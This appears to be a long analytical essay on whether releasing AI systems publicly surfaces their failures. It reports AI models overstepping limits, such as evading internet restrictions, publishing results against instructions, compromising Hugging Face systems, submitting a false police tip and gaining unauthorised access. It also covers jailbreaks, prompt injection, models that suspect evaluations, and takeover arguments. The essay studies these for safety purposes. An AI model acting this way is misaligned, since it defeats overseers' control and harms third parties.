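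### Filters around Claude

The most detailed public record of such an effort concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that check what users ask and what Claude answers, and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. Anthropic writes rules about what to allow and forbid, uses a model to generate many examples of each, and trains the classifiers on them. When a new type of attack appears, the company can revise the rules and generate new examples.

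In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on most or all of the forbidden questions in a field. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none found one. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions, so the researchers built a more practical version. This version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in the sample.

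Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days. Over the last two days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, which made the attackers' task easier than it would be against a company that responds. Participants could also use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would find much harder to judge.

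This supports premise 1, that exposure reveals flaws. But Anthropic got the result from a one-week demonstration about chemical weapons and did not need to release a new product for general use. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes Anthropic's later offer of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system it had not yet released.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing revealed two classes of attack that worked because the earlier classifier judged answers without seeing the questions. The researchers changed the classifier to judge each answer in the context of the whole exchange, then reduced the computation the system needed in two further steps. In the table, a flaw is high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected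 model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Whole-exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

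The reduction in computation is large and certain. The improvement in security is probably real but harder to establish, because testers found so few flaws. If the production version were no better than the older classifiers, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one flaw in 198,000 attempts. The forbidden questions and the rewards also changed between tests.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the production version in about 1,736 hours. By the 3/n rule, this gives 95% confidence that similar testers would need more than about 580 hours on average to find one. A well-funded group could easily spend that long. According to a footnote, no participant in the bounty programme had found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage version either, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

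An attack can also get past a model's safeguards without giving the attacker much useful help. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a hard science test using two attacks of the kinds that had beaten the older system. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other, so an attacker who can't check the answers would get unreliable instructions. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

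Bounty hunters found the security flaws in these systems, while real traffic was most useful for measuring needless refusals. Ordinary users supply plenty of harmless requests that a filter might wrongly block, but few of them are skilled at breaking one. Anthropic ran the production version on a month of Claude's actual conversations, without letting it intervene, to see how often it would have done so.

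### Repair from a few examples

A developer can also accept that some attacks will get through and try to respond quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this approach by using a model to generate many variations of each new jailbreak, then training a filter on them. After seeing only a few examples, the best method greatly reduced the success of both the original attacks and similar ones it had not seen, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests. This is more encouraging than the Go results, but the unseen attacks came from the researchers' benchmark, not from attackers adapting to the new filter.

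How quickly a developer responds also depends on when it notices the attack. A person who finds a valuable jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret and use it sparingly, though many bounty hunters report theirs for money.

Some developers don't protect new models even against publicly known attacks. In May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the new DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Unskilled attackers could get past the model's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, depending on the subject. The earlier model had been released publicly and its flaw published, but DeepSeek evidently didn't use that experience to protect the next model.

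Downloadable models, which developers can't repair after release, are even harder to protect. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove such a model's tendency to refuse and switch off any filters around it.

### Fewer successes, higher costs or no attacks left

Developers who report progress against jailbreaks may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that fewer attacks succeed, that successful attacks take more effort, or that no attack still works.

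Testing with a fixed set of attacks can show that fewer of them succeed, as with the fall from 86% to 4.4%. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that combines four public tests with a new test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques. The index also measures whether models answer harmless requests, so a developer can't score well by making a model refuse everything. But the Go experiments showed how easily a developer can defend against known attacks, so a good score is much weaker evidence of protection against new techniques than against published ones.

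AISI has measured how long its experts need to jailbreak AI systems. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological weapons. The experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known jailbreak. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. A novice would presumably need much longer. This gain is substantial but not typical. AISI found much less progress on other subjects and in some companies' models, including recent ones that still fell to basic attacks.

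FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimated that reliably breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, and only $24 in Grok's weakest area. It found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, the test used about 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques. Gleave, who also worked on the Go experiments, said it was deliberately not the hardest possible test, because the attacks didn't adapt to the model's replies.

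There is no good evidence that any model can resist every attack. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Results from 2026 were similar for hacking requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that finding it took them six hours. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

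The next model, GPT-5.6, shows why the three claims need to be kept separate. According to a summary by the security company Penligent, OpenAI reported in July that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's test that month. Both results can be right, because AISI's experts had extensive inside access and could adapt their attacks, while FAR.AI used prepared attacks from outside. OpenAI had made the model hard to break for people who rely on known techniques, but not unbreakable.

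Making attacks harder is still worthwhile, because many would-be attackers will give up after an hour, and those who persist give the developer more chances to notice them. AISI also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay misuse, which gives society time to prepare before the same abilities become easy to get elsewhere. But attackers can switch models as well as techniques, so making one model cost $14,000 to break prevents little harm if another can give the same help and costs $24 to break.

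*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed rating jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Developers could use these ratings to report whether dangerous jailbreaks are becoming rarer, instead of counting trivial and serious ones together.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

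Even a low success rate for prompt injection is a concern, because one piece of hostile text can reach many users. Suppose an agent's defences stop 99% of injections. If 100,000 agents read the same web page, the injection will still succeed against about 1,000 of them. The users have done nothing unusual and may never see the injected text.

One response is to layer filters. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past both, but the second filter adds nothing if it misses the same attacks as the first. Cunningham and colleagues tested a simple detector that reads Claude's internal activity. The detector and a separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, and the detector-classifier pair blocked more attacks.

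Layers can also fail because of ordinary software errors. During the first bounty programme, one apparent universal jailbreak worked only because of a bug in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. A filter weaker than the model it guards may also miss content that the model can interpret, so a more capable model can be easier to attack unless its filters improve too.

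A different approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage. For an agent,

expected harm = injections read × chance of deception × chance that the harmful action goes through × damage.

Better training and filters reduce the chance that an attacker deceives a model, but probably not to zero. Ordinary software outside the model can sometimes make a particular action impossible. An agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it, even if an attacker deceives the agent. If the agent may pay only a fixed list of people, an injected instruction to pay a stranger will fail. Such software is Anderson's small security-critical core. The payment rules can have bugs, but engineers can find and permanently fix bugs in ordinary code.

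Limits of this kind work best when the dangerous action is easy to define and the agent seldom needs it. An agent that manages email has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so a successful injection could make it leak private information in an email it is allowed to send. Asking the user to approve every message would reduce that risk, but people who approve dozens of messages a day will probably stop reading them. Anderson doubted that companies would adopt a minimal secure core soon, because it would make software harder to develop for and so less attractive. Developers of agents have a similar reason to avoid strict limits, since each permission they withhold makes the agent less useful.

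## Failures that use reveals late or not at all

Someone who breaks a chatbot on purpose knows that it has failed, but premise 1 also requires developers to learn of failures in ordinary use. They may not learn of a failure if it is too rare to appear in tests, if its harm comes much later, if the people affected don't report it, or if the system behaves differently when it seems to be in a test.

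### Delay, silence and rarity

Suppose the harm from a failure becomes visible only after D days. By day T after release, the developer has received about

uses per day × failure rate × share reported × (T − D)

reports. Take a chatbot with 20 million uses a day that gives a harmful piece of advice once in a million uses, or 20 times a day. If users report one such failure in 100 and the harm takes 60 days to show, the developer should expect the first report around day 65. By then the chatbot has failed about 1,300 times. A developer who replaces the model every few weeks will also be reading about a version that nobody uses any more.

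With ten times as many users, the first report arrives only slightly sooner, after about 60 days instead of 65, and the chatbot has failed about 12,000 times by then. Wide release speeds up learning about failures that people notice at once, but it mostly adds to the harm when that harm takes months to appear.

A test of 10,000 uses has only a 1% chance of showing a failure that happens once in a million uses, while the public version would produce 20 such failures a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to anticipate these failures from a small test. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may lead to a dangerous answer on one attempt and a harmless one on the next. The chance that a given prompt produces the dangerous behaviour is called its elicitation probability. The researchers use the highest elicitation probabilities in the test,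 rather than a count of failures, to forecast what will happen with many more prompts.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 random prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer. The riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 100,000, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. Asking each of the 10,000 prompts once would almost certainly produce no dangerous answers, so a tester who only counted failures would report none. But if the pattern continues, the riskiest of ten million prompts will produce a dangerous answer about one time in ten.

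The forecast is reliable only if the pattern continues and the test prompts resemble what people will ask after release. That resemblance is hard to ensure when a new ability attracts new uses.

### What OpenAI learned from its own staff

OpenAI's July 2026 case is strong evidence that use can reveal what tests miss. Staff used a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI reported that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a restriction got in their way, but the new model often kept trying and looked for ways around it. In one case, it published results on a public website despite instructions to share them only within the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the results and used them in their own work.

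OpenAI noted that tests designed for shorter tasks can miss what a persistent model does over hours or days. OpenAI's controls also judged each action separately, and some actions looked acceptable individually even though the sequence was an attempt to evade a control.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reads the model's whole sequence of actions, pauses the session if something looks wrong and alerts the user. According to OpenAI, improving the model's results on the new tests also made it behave more safely in real use, which suggests the repairs helped with more than the particular incidents.

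Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

The evidence that the repair worked is weaker than the evidence that use revealed the failures. OpenAI designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind, so replaying the incidents is a fairly easy test. Several weeks of limited use may also include too few long tasks to show much. If staff ran 3,000 long tasks without a serious failure, the 3/n rule would show only that the serious failure rate was probably below one in 1,000.

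### The same kind of failure in September

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's November account of its safety procedures.

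This kind of failure had therefore persisted, since in both cases a model worked around a restriction to finish its task. A more serious example came to light in July. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that models in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for those tests, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

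These three cases show that fixing a tendency in one setting may leave it in place elsewhere. They don't show that the July repairs failed, because OpenAI had made those repairs for staff use of one model. The Hugging Face incident happened in an evaluation and the September one in training, where different controls applied. Outsiders also can't tell whether the failure had become rarer, because OpenAI hasn't published how many long tasks its models attempted in each setting.

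OpenAI detected the September failure quickly. A Chinese news report, 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), says the company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less severe than the earlier ones, but the agent had tried one route after another until it found a gap, even though the training already penalised escapes of this kind. OpenAI closed the gap with two separate controls and decided not to resume that training run.

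By November, OpenAI was running its frontier training without live internet access. This removes the opportunity for such failures during training, but it also keeps the developer from observing how the model behaves with access, so the first evidence of that may come after release.

### Failures that Anthropic found months later

Anthropic took much longer to notice some failures in its own tests. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a false tip through the police's online form. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

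The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam filter had prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also meant that no detective followed up the tip and complained about the wasted time. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

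The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required payment or a credential. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and that most were examples of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI had found the same tendency in its own model. Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

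More serious failures stayed hidden even longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. The fourth happened in January, but staff found it only in August, when they were gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, and noticed some that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, 9.2 million of which Claude reviewed in more detail, and found no other case as serious.

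According to 千龙网, at least two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Nobody was likely to report these failures, so Anthropic could learn of them only from its own records. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that for most evaluations it had run automated reviews on only a sample of the records, and only afterwards. Sampling works well for estimating how often common failures occur but badly for finding rare ones. A company that reviews a random tenth of its records has a 10% chance of seeing any particular incident and about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one of four incidents.

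Problems can also persist after they are detected if the people responsible don't believe the warnings. Anthropic's automated monitors correctly flagged some training tasks that rewarded cheating or had other defects, but human reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

Public release probably would not have revealed the four break-ins any sooner. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Claude's public versions also have safeguards that Anthropic had switched off for the tests. The difference between an alarm within 15 minutes and a discovery after seven months came from monitoring, not from the number of users.

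### Models that suspect a test

In the four break-ins, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's preliminary explanation was partly that Claude had reasoned away signs that the systems it was attacking were real. That isn't a full explanation, because Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers made it clearer that the situation was real.

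The more common worry is that a model behaves well because it suspects a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that models can increasingly tell when someone is evaluating them, so evaluators have to guess how a model would behave if it didn't know it was being watched. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

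This makes a very encouraging series of results harder to interpret. Anthropic tested whether its models, when placed in a deliberately weakened sandbox, would use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Share of scenarios in which it used out-of-bounds credentials or files |
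|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell by more than nine-tenths from Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5 and then barely changed. The newer models may really be less inclined to break out, or they may have become better at recognising the test. If a is the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, then

measured rate = a × rate when suspicious + (1 − a) × rate when not suspicious.

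In the worst case, a model that suspects a test 96% of the time during testing might never misbehave when it is suspicious, but misbehave half the time when it isn't. Its measured failure rate would be only 2%. If it suspected a test in just 5% of comparable real tasks, it would fail in 47.5% of them.

The real position is probably much better than that. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or changing its behaviour. Help Net Security also reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, yet did almost no better than Opus 5.5. If suspicion were the main cause of the low rates, the difference would probably be larger. This is weak evidence, because a model can be suspicious without saying so, and Google's accidental penalty showed how training can remove such statements from a model's reasoning.

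Even if the improvement is real, it may not have come from public use. During a month-long review in the spring, Anthropic found that more than 10% of its training tasks were faulty, and it reinstated them only after fixing them. To see how such tasks affect a model, it trained one on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. Developers can remove faulty training tasks before anyone outside the company uses the model.

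### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer can also make a test resemble real use so closely that a model can't easily tell them apart. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's method for doing this, called Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones.

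The method is good at catching failures that users wouldn't report, because a model checks every reply. It also largely avoids being recognised as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they recorded predicted rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They compared their predictions with two simpler forecasts. One used difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, which OpenAI already relied on for launch decisions. The other assumed that the rates would stay the same as the previous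 model's.

| Compared with | Categories of misbehaviour | Simulation closer | Simpler forecast closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts | 9 kinds of disallowed content | 6 | 3 |
| No change | All 20 | 11 | 9 |
| No change | 11 whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 | 3 |
| No change | 9 whose rate changed less | 3 | 6 |

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming no change. This is only weak evidence against it, because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's, and a developer most needs warning of the rates that will change. Across the releases, when the rate of a category of disallowed content changed substantially, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor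 of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At 20 million replies a day, that would mean about 7,000 cases a day instead of the predicted 340. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. They estimated that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

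They also reported that their audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This is encouraging for finding new failures, but it concerns one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and websites, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When they gave the second model enough context, including the original code, an AI judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Simulating tools could help restore some of the evidence that developers lose when they cut off internet access.

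### What the public adds

Simulation requires real conversations, and public use is the best source of them. But those conversations can be with the previous model, so a developer can learn a lot about how a new model will behave before anyone uses it. This weakens the case for releasing a model to find its common failures.

Public use is still better at revealing rarer failures. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A chatbot with 20 million messages a day could therefore fail in some particular way almost 100 times a day without the simulation detecting it. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that the previous model lacked. And since the simulation generates only one reply, it can't show harm that develops over weeks.

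Whether the developer learns from public use depends on monitoring. Suppose staff give a system 100,000 tasks a day and monitoring catches half of its failures, while the public gives it 20 million tasks a day and only one failure in 1,000 leads to a report. If a flaw causes failures at the same rate in both groups, public use produces 200 times as many failures as staff use, but the developer learns of two and a half times as many from staff. If the developer monitored both groups equally well, it would find 200 times as many failures in public use. But a company can't watch hundreds of millions of private conversations as closely as its employees' work without a serious loss of privacy.

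Staff are also not typical users. A trial with several thousand volunteers from different backgrounds could reveal many of the failures staff miss, and the developer could monitor it closely with the volunteers' consent. Full public release is most useful for finding failures that are too rare or unusual to appear in such a trial, provided that they can be noticed quickly and are not too harmful.

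The order of these stages is based on the assumption that the danger increases as more people gain access. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that external deployment is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face incident supports this. He and some other evaluators want outside testing to begin during training, but some testers told Axios they now get days instead of weeks to test models before a release.

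Outsiders also learn much less from public use than developers do because, as OpenAI points out, the most informative evidence is often in private conversations that only the developer can study. When Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and 64% of the time the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better. An outside researcher can therefore roughly check a developer's claims, but can't yet verify that a failure has become half as common.

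## Failures that cannot be allowed to happen once

Public release reveals rare failures by letting them happen to people. Premise 5 requires that the harm be tolerable, as it is with a chatbot's wrong date for a battle or most of the minor crashes in Waymo's record. This premise is harder to satisfy as AI systems become more capable, because the harm from each failure can grow faster than fixes reduce the number of failures.

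### Severity can cancel a better rate

The expected harm from a system is

uses × failure rate × average harm per failure.

Suppose a chatbot gives bad financial advice once in 10,000 uses, and each mistake costs the user $100, for an average loss of one cent per use. Its successor can move money by itself and makes mistakes a tenth as often, but each one costs $1,000. The developer can truthfully report that the failure rate fell by 90%, even though users still lose an average of one cent per use.

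Averages can also hide where the harm comes from. Suppose a system fails a million times, and one failure costs $10 million while the rest cost $1 each. That one failure accounts for 91% of the harm. Almost every user report will be about the $1 failures, but halving their number would reduce the total harm by less than 5%.

### Survivors, time and a way back

In the basic model of reliability growth, the developer repairs a flaw only after it causes a failure, so repair cannot prevent the first failure from that flaw. For example, if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance per use of doing something irreversible, and people use it 20 million times a day, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 50 days.

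Repair can help if the flaw gives a milder warning first. Suppose a flaw causes w mild failures, on average, for each catastrophic one. The developer notices a share s of the mild failures and fixes the flaw completely the first time it notices one. The chance that the catastrophe comes before the fix is

1 / (1 + sw).

If a flaw causes 99 mild failures for each catastrophic one and the developer notices every mild failure, the chance that the flaw causes a catastrophe before it is repaired is 1%. If the developer notices only one mild failure in 50, the chance is about 34%. Even 1% per flaw is too high if a system has many such flaws. With 100 of them, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe before repair is 63%.

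Learning by repair therefore works only if people survive the failure, can act on it, and have enough time between the warning and the worst of the harm. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back the flattering version of GPT-4o, which was fast enough for that failure. But if one harmful program doubled in number every hour, there would be almost 17 million copies after 24 hours.

The developer must also be able to withdraw the system. It can't do this once it has released a model's weights, the parameters that people download to run the model themselves. People can still learn from the release, because outside researchers can study the model and publish improvements. But an attacker can ignore the improvements and keep the old copy, so the safety of the newest version matters less than that of the most dangerous version still in circulation. OpenAI partly accepted this in its 2025 statement,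 which said that developers who consider sharing weights should first examine how a malicious person could modify the model, including by further training. They have to do this before release because they can't recall the weights if the assessment turns out to be wrong.

### The argument that the first critical try must succeed

Alignment researcher John Wentworth begins *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) by accepting most of the case for trial and error. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. If they can do this with AI, Wentworth expects humanity to survive. It follows that if AI does kill everyone, this process most likely broke down, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on how that could happen.

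Wentworth mentions two well-known ways iteration can fail. Abilities could jump so suddenly that the first system after the jump has to be right, or a system could behave well in order to deceive its developers. He thinks some duller ways are more robust, such as people hiding problems from themselves. If a software company pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard, they will fix some errors and make the program fail silently on others. He argues that training a model on human approval has the same effect, because it rewards mistakes that people overlook. The flattery in GPT-4o and Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning are milder examples.

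People may also not know what to look for. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody thinks to ask whether it can be turned into a bomb. Warnings help only if people can check them. A medieval lord who has never seen gunpowder can't easily tell which of two advisers is right about what it does. Feedback can also be too slow. Leaded petrol made engines run better, and a test would have had to run for decades at large scale to reveal the harm.

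The argument shows where to look for catastrophes but not much about how likely they are. Suppose trial and error fails in 10% of possible futures, and catastrophe occurs in half of those but only 1% of the others. About 85% of catastrophes would then come from futures in which trial and error fails, as Wentworth expects, but the overall risk of catastrophe would be about 6%. Someone who thinks trial and error fails in 80% of futures would, with the same catastrophe rates, get a risk of about 40%.

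Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has roughly these steps:

1. If AI keeps improving, developers will eventually build a system that could prevent people from correcting it or shutting it down.
2. Before that point, people can survive a misaligned system and learn from it. Afterwards, they can't.
3. All the evidence about whether the methods work must therefore come from systems that were too weak to escape correction.
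4. The first system strong enough to escape will differ from those systems in ways that matter, so methods that worked on them may fail.
5. The methods therefore have to work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tried them.

Steps 2 and 3 follow almost directly from what it means to escape correction. The disagreement is mostly about step 4. A weak system might behave well because it has good values or because it can't gain anything by behaving badly, and its behavior looks the same in both cases until it becomes strong enough to gain from behaving badly.

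Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). OpenAI had written that, because it was uncertain, it would learn from iterative deployment. MIRI replied in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would cause human extinction, the right response to uncertainty is to wait until somebody knows how to build it safely.

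### Replies from Christiano and OpenAI

Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, answered an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing useful before it, and he accused Yudkowsky of often conflating the two claims. Researchers can, for example, build small models of alignment failures and test whether they understand a model's internal workings. They can even study in advance how an AI might learn to behave well only to deceive its overseers.

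Christiano also expected abilities to grow gradually. Training rewards impressive results, so it discourages systems from hiding what they can do. Before any AI can invent a decisive weapon, slightly less capable ones should exist, and some of them could help with alignment research. Developers could also keep training as ability increases, so they wouldn't have to transfer a method from a weak system to a very strong one all at once.

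This is a good reply to the claim that earlier evidence is worthless, but it gives limited support to public release. Christiano's examples are mostly experiments that a laboratory could run without releasing anything. He also conceded that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it until it is too late. He thought people would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning instead of feedback for some of the most important questions. He also thought an abrupt AI takeover was quite possible, with only a few years between weak systems and very strong ones.

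OpenAI relies more heavily on the assumption that AI progress is continuous. It had earlier expected a single moment of change, which a developer can only practise for. By 2025 it described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, each of which helps developers prepare for the next. OpenAI compared the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because whether people thought it helped or harmed safety depended on whether they already expected gradual or sudden change. Mowshowitz disputed three assumptions, including that progress will involve no phase changes.

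OpenAI's argument requires continuity, but it also requires that lessons from one system hold for the next and that developers have time to apply them.

### Facts that would decide between them

Dangerous abilities can appear suddenly even when general progress looks smooth. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. A modest improvement on a test of single steps can therefore turn a negligible danger into a serious one.

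The record of OpenAI's models is similarly mixed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses newly published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later training made models much more capable in that time. By GPT-6.2 it had fallen greatly. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thought possible but unlikely. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If that is right, a smooth curve is little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that he expected further jumps in ability at least as large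 as those of the previous three years.

It matters even more whether lessons from earlier models apply to new ones. To test this, researchers could use the record of earlier models to list the failures they expect from a new model before training it, then count how many of its serious failures were on the list. The incidents of 2026 provide mixed evidence. The failures of OpenAI's long-running model in July were unexpected, but they were a useful warning because other models later worked around restrictions too. Alignment training also carried over only partly. According to Pachocki, the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems kept to a limit on manipulating people for access but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training by OpenAI.

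Third, public use may teach a company about its next release, but too late to guide how it trains the next model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that figures Anthropic published in December include three unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored markedly higher than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, in which public use was still revealing flaws.

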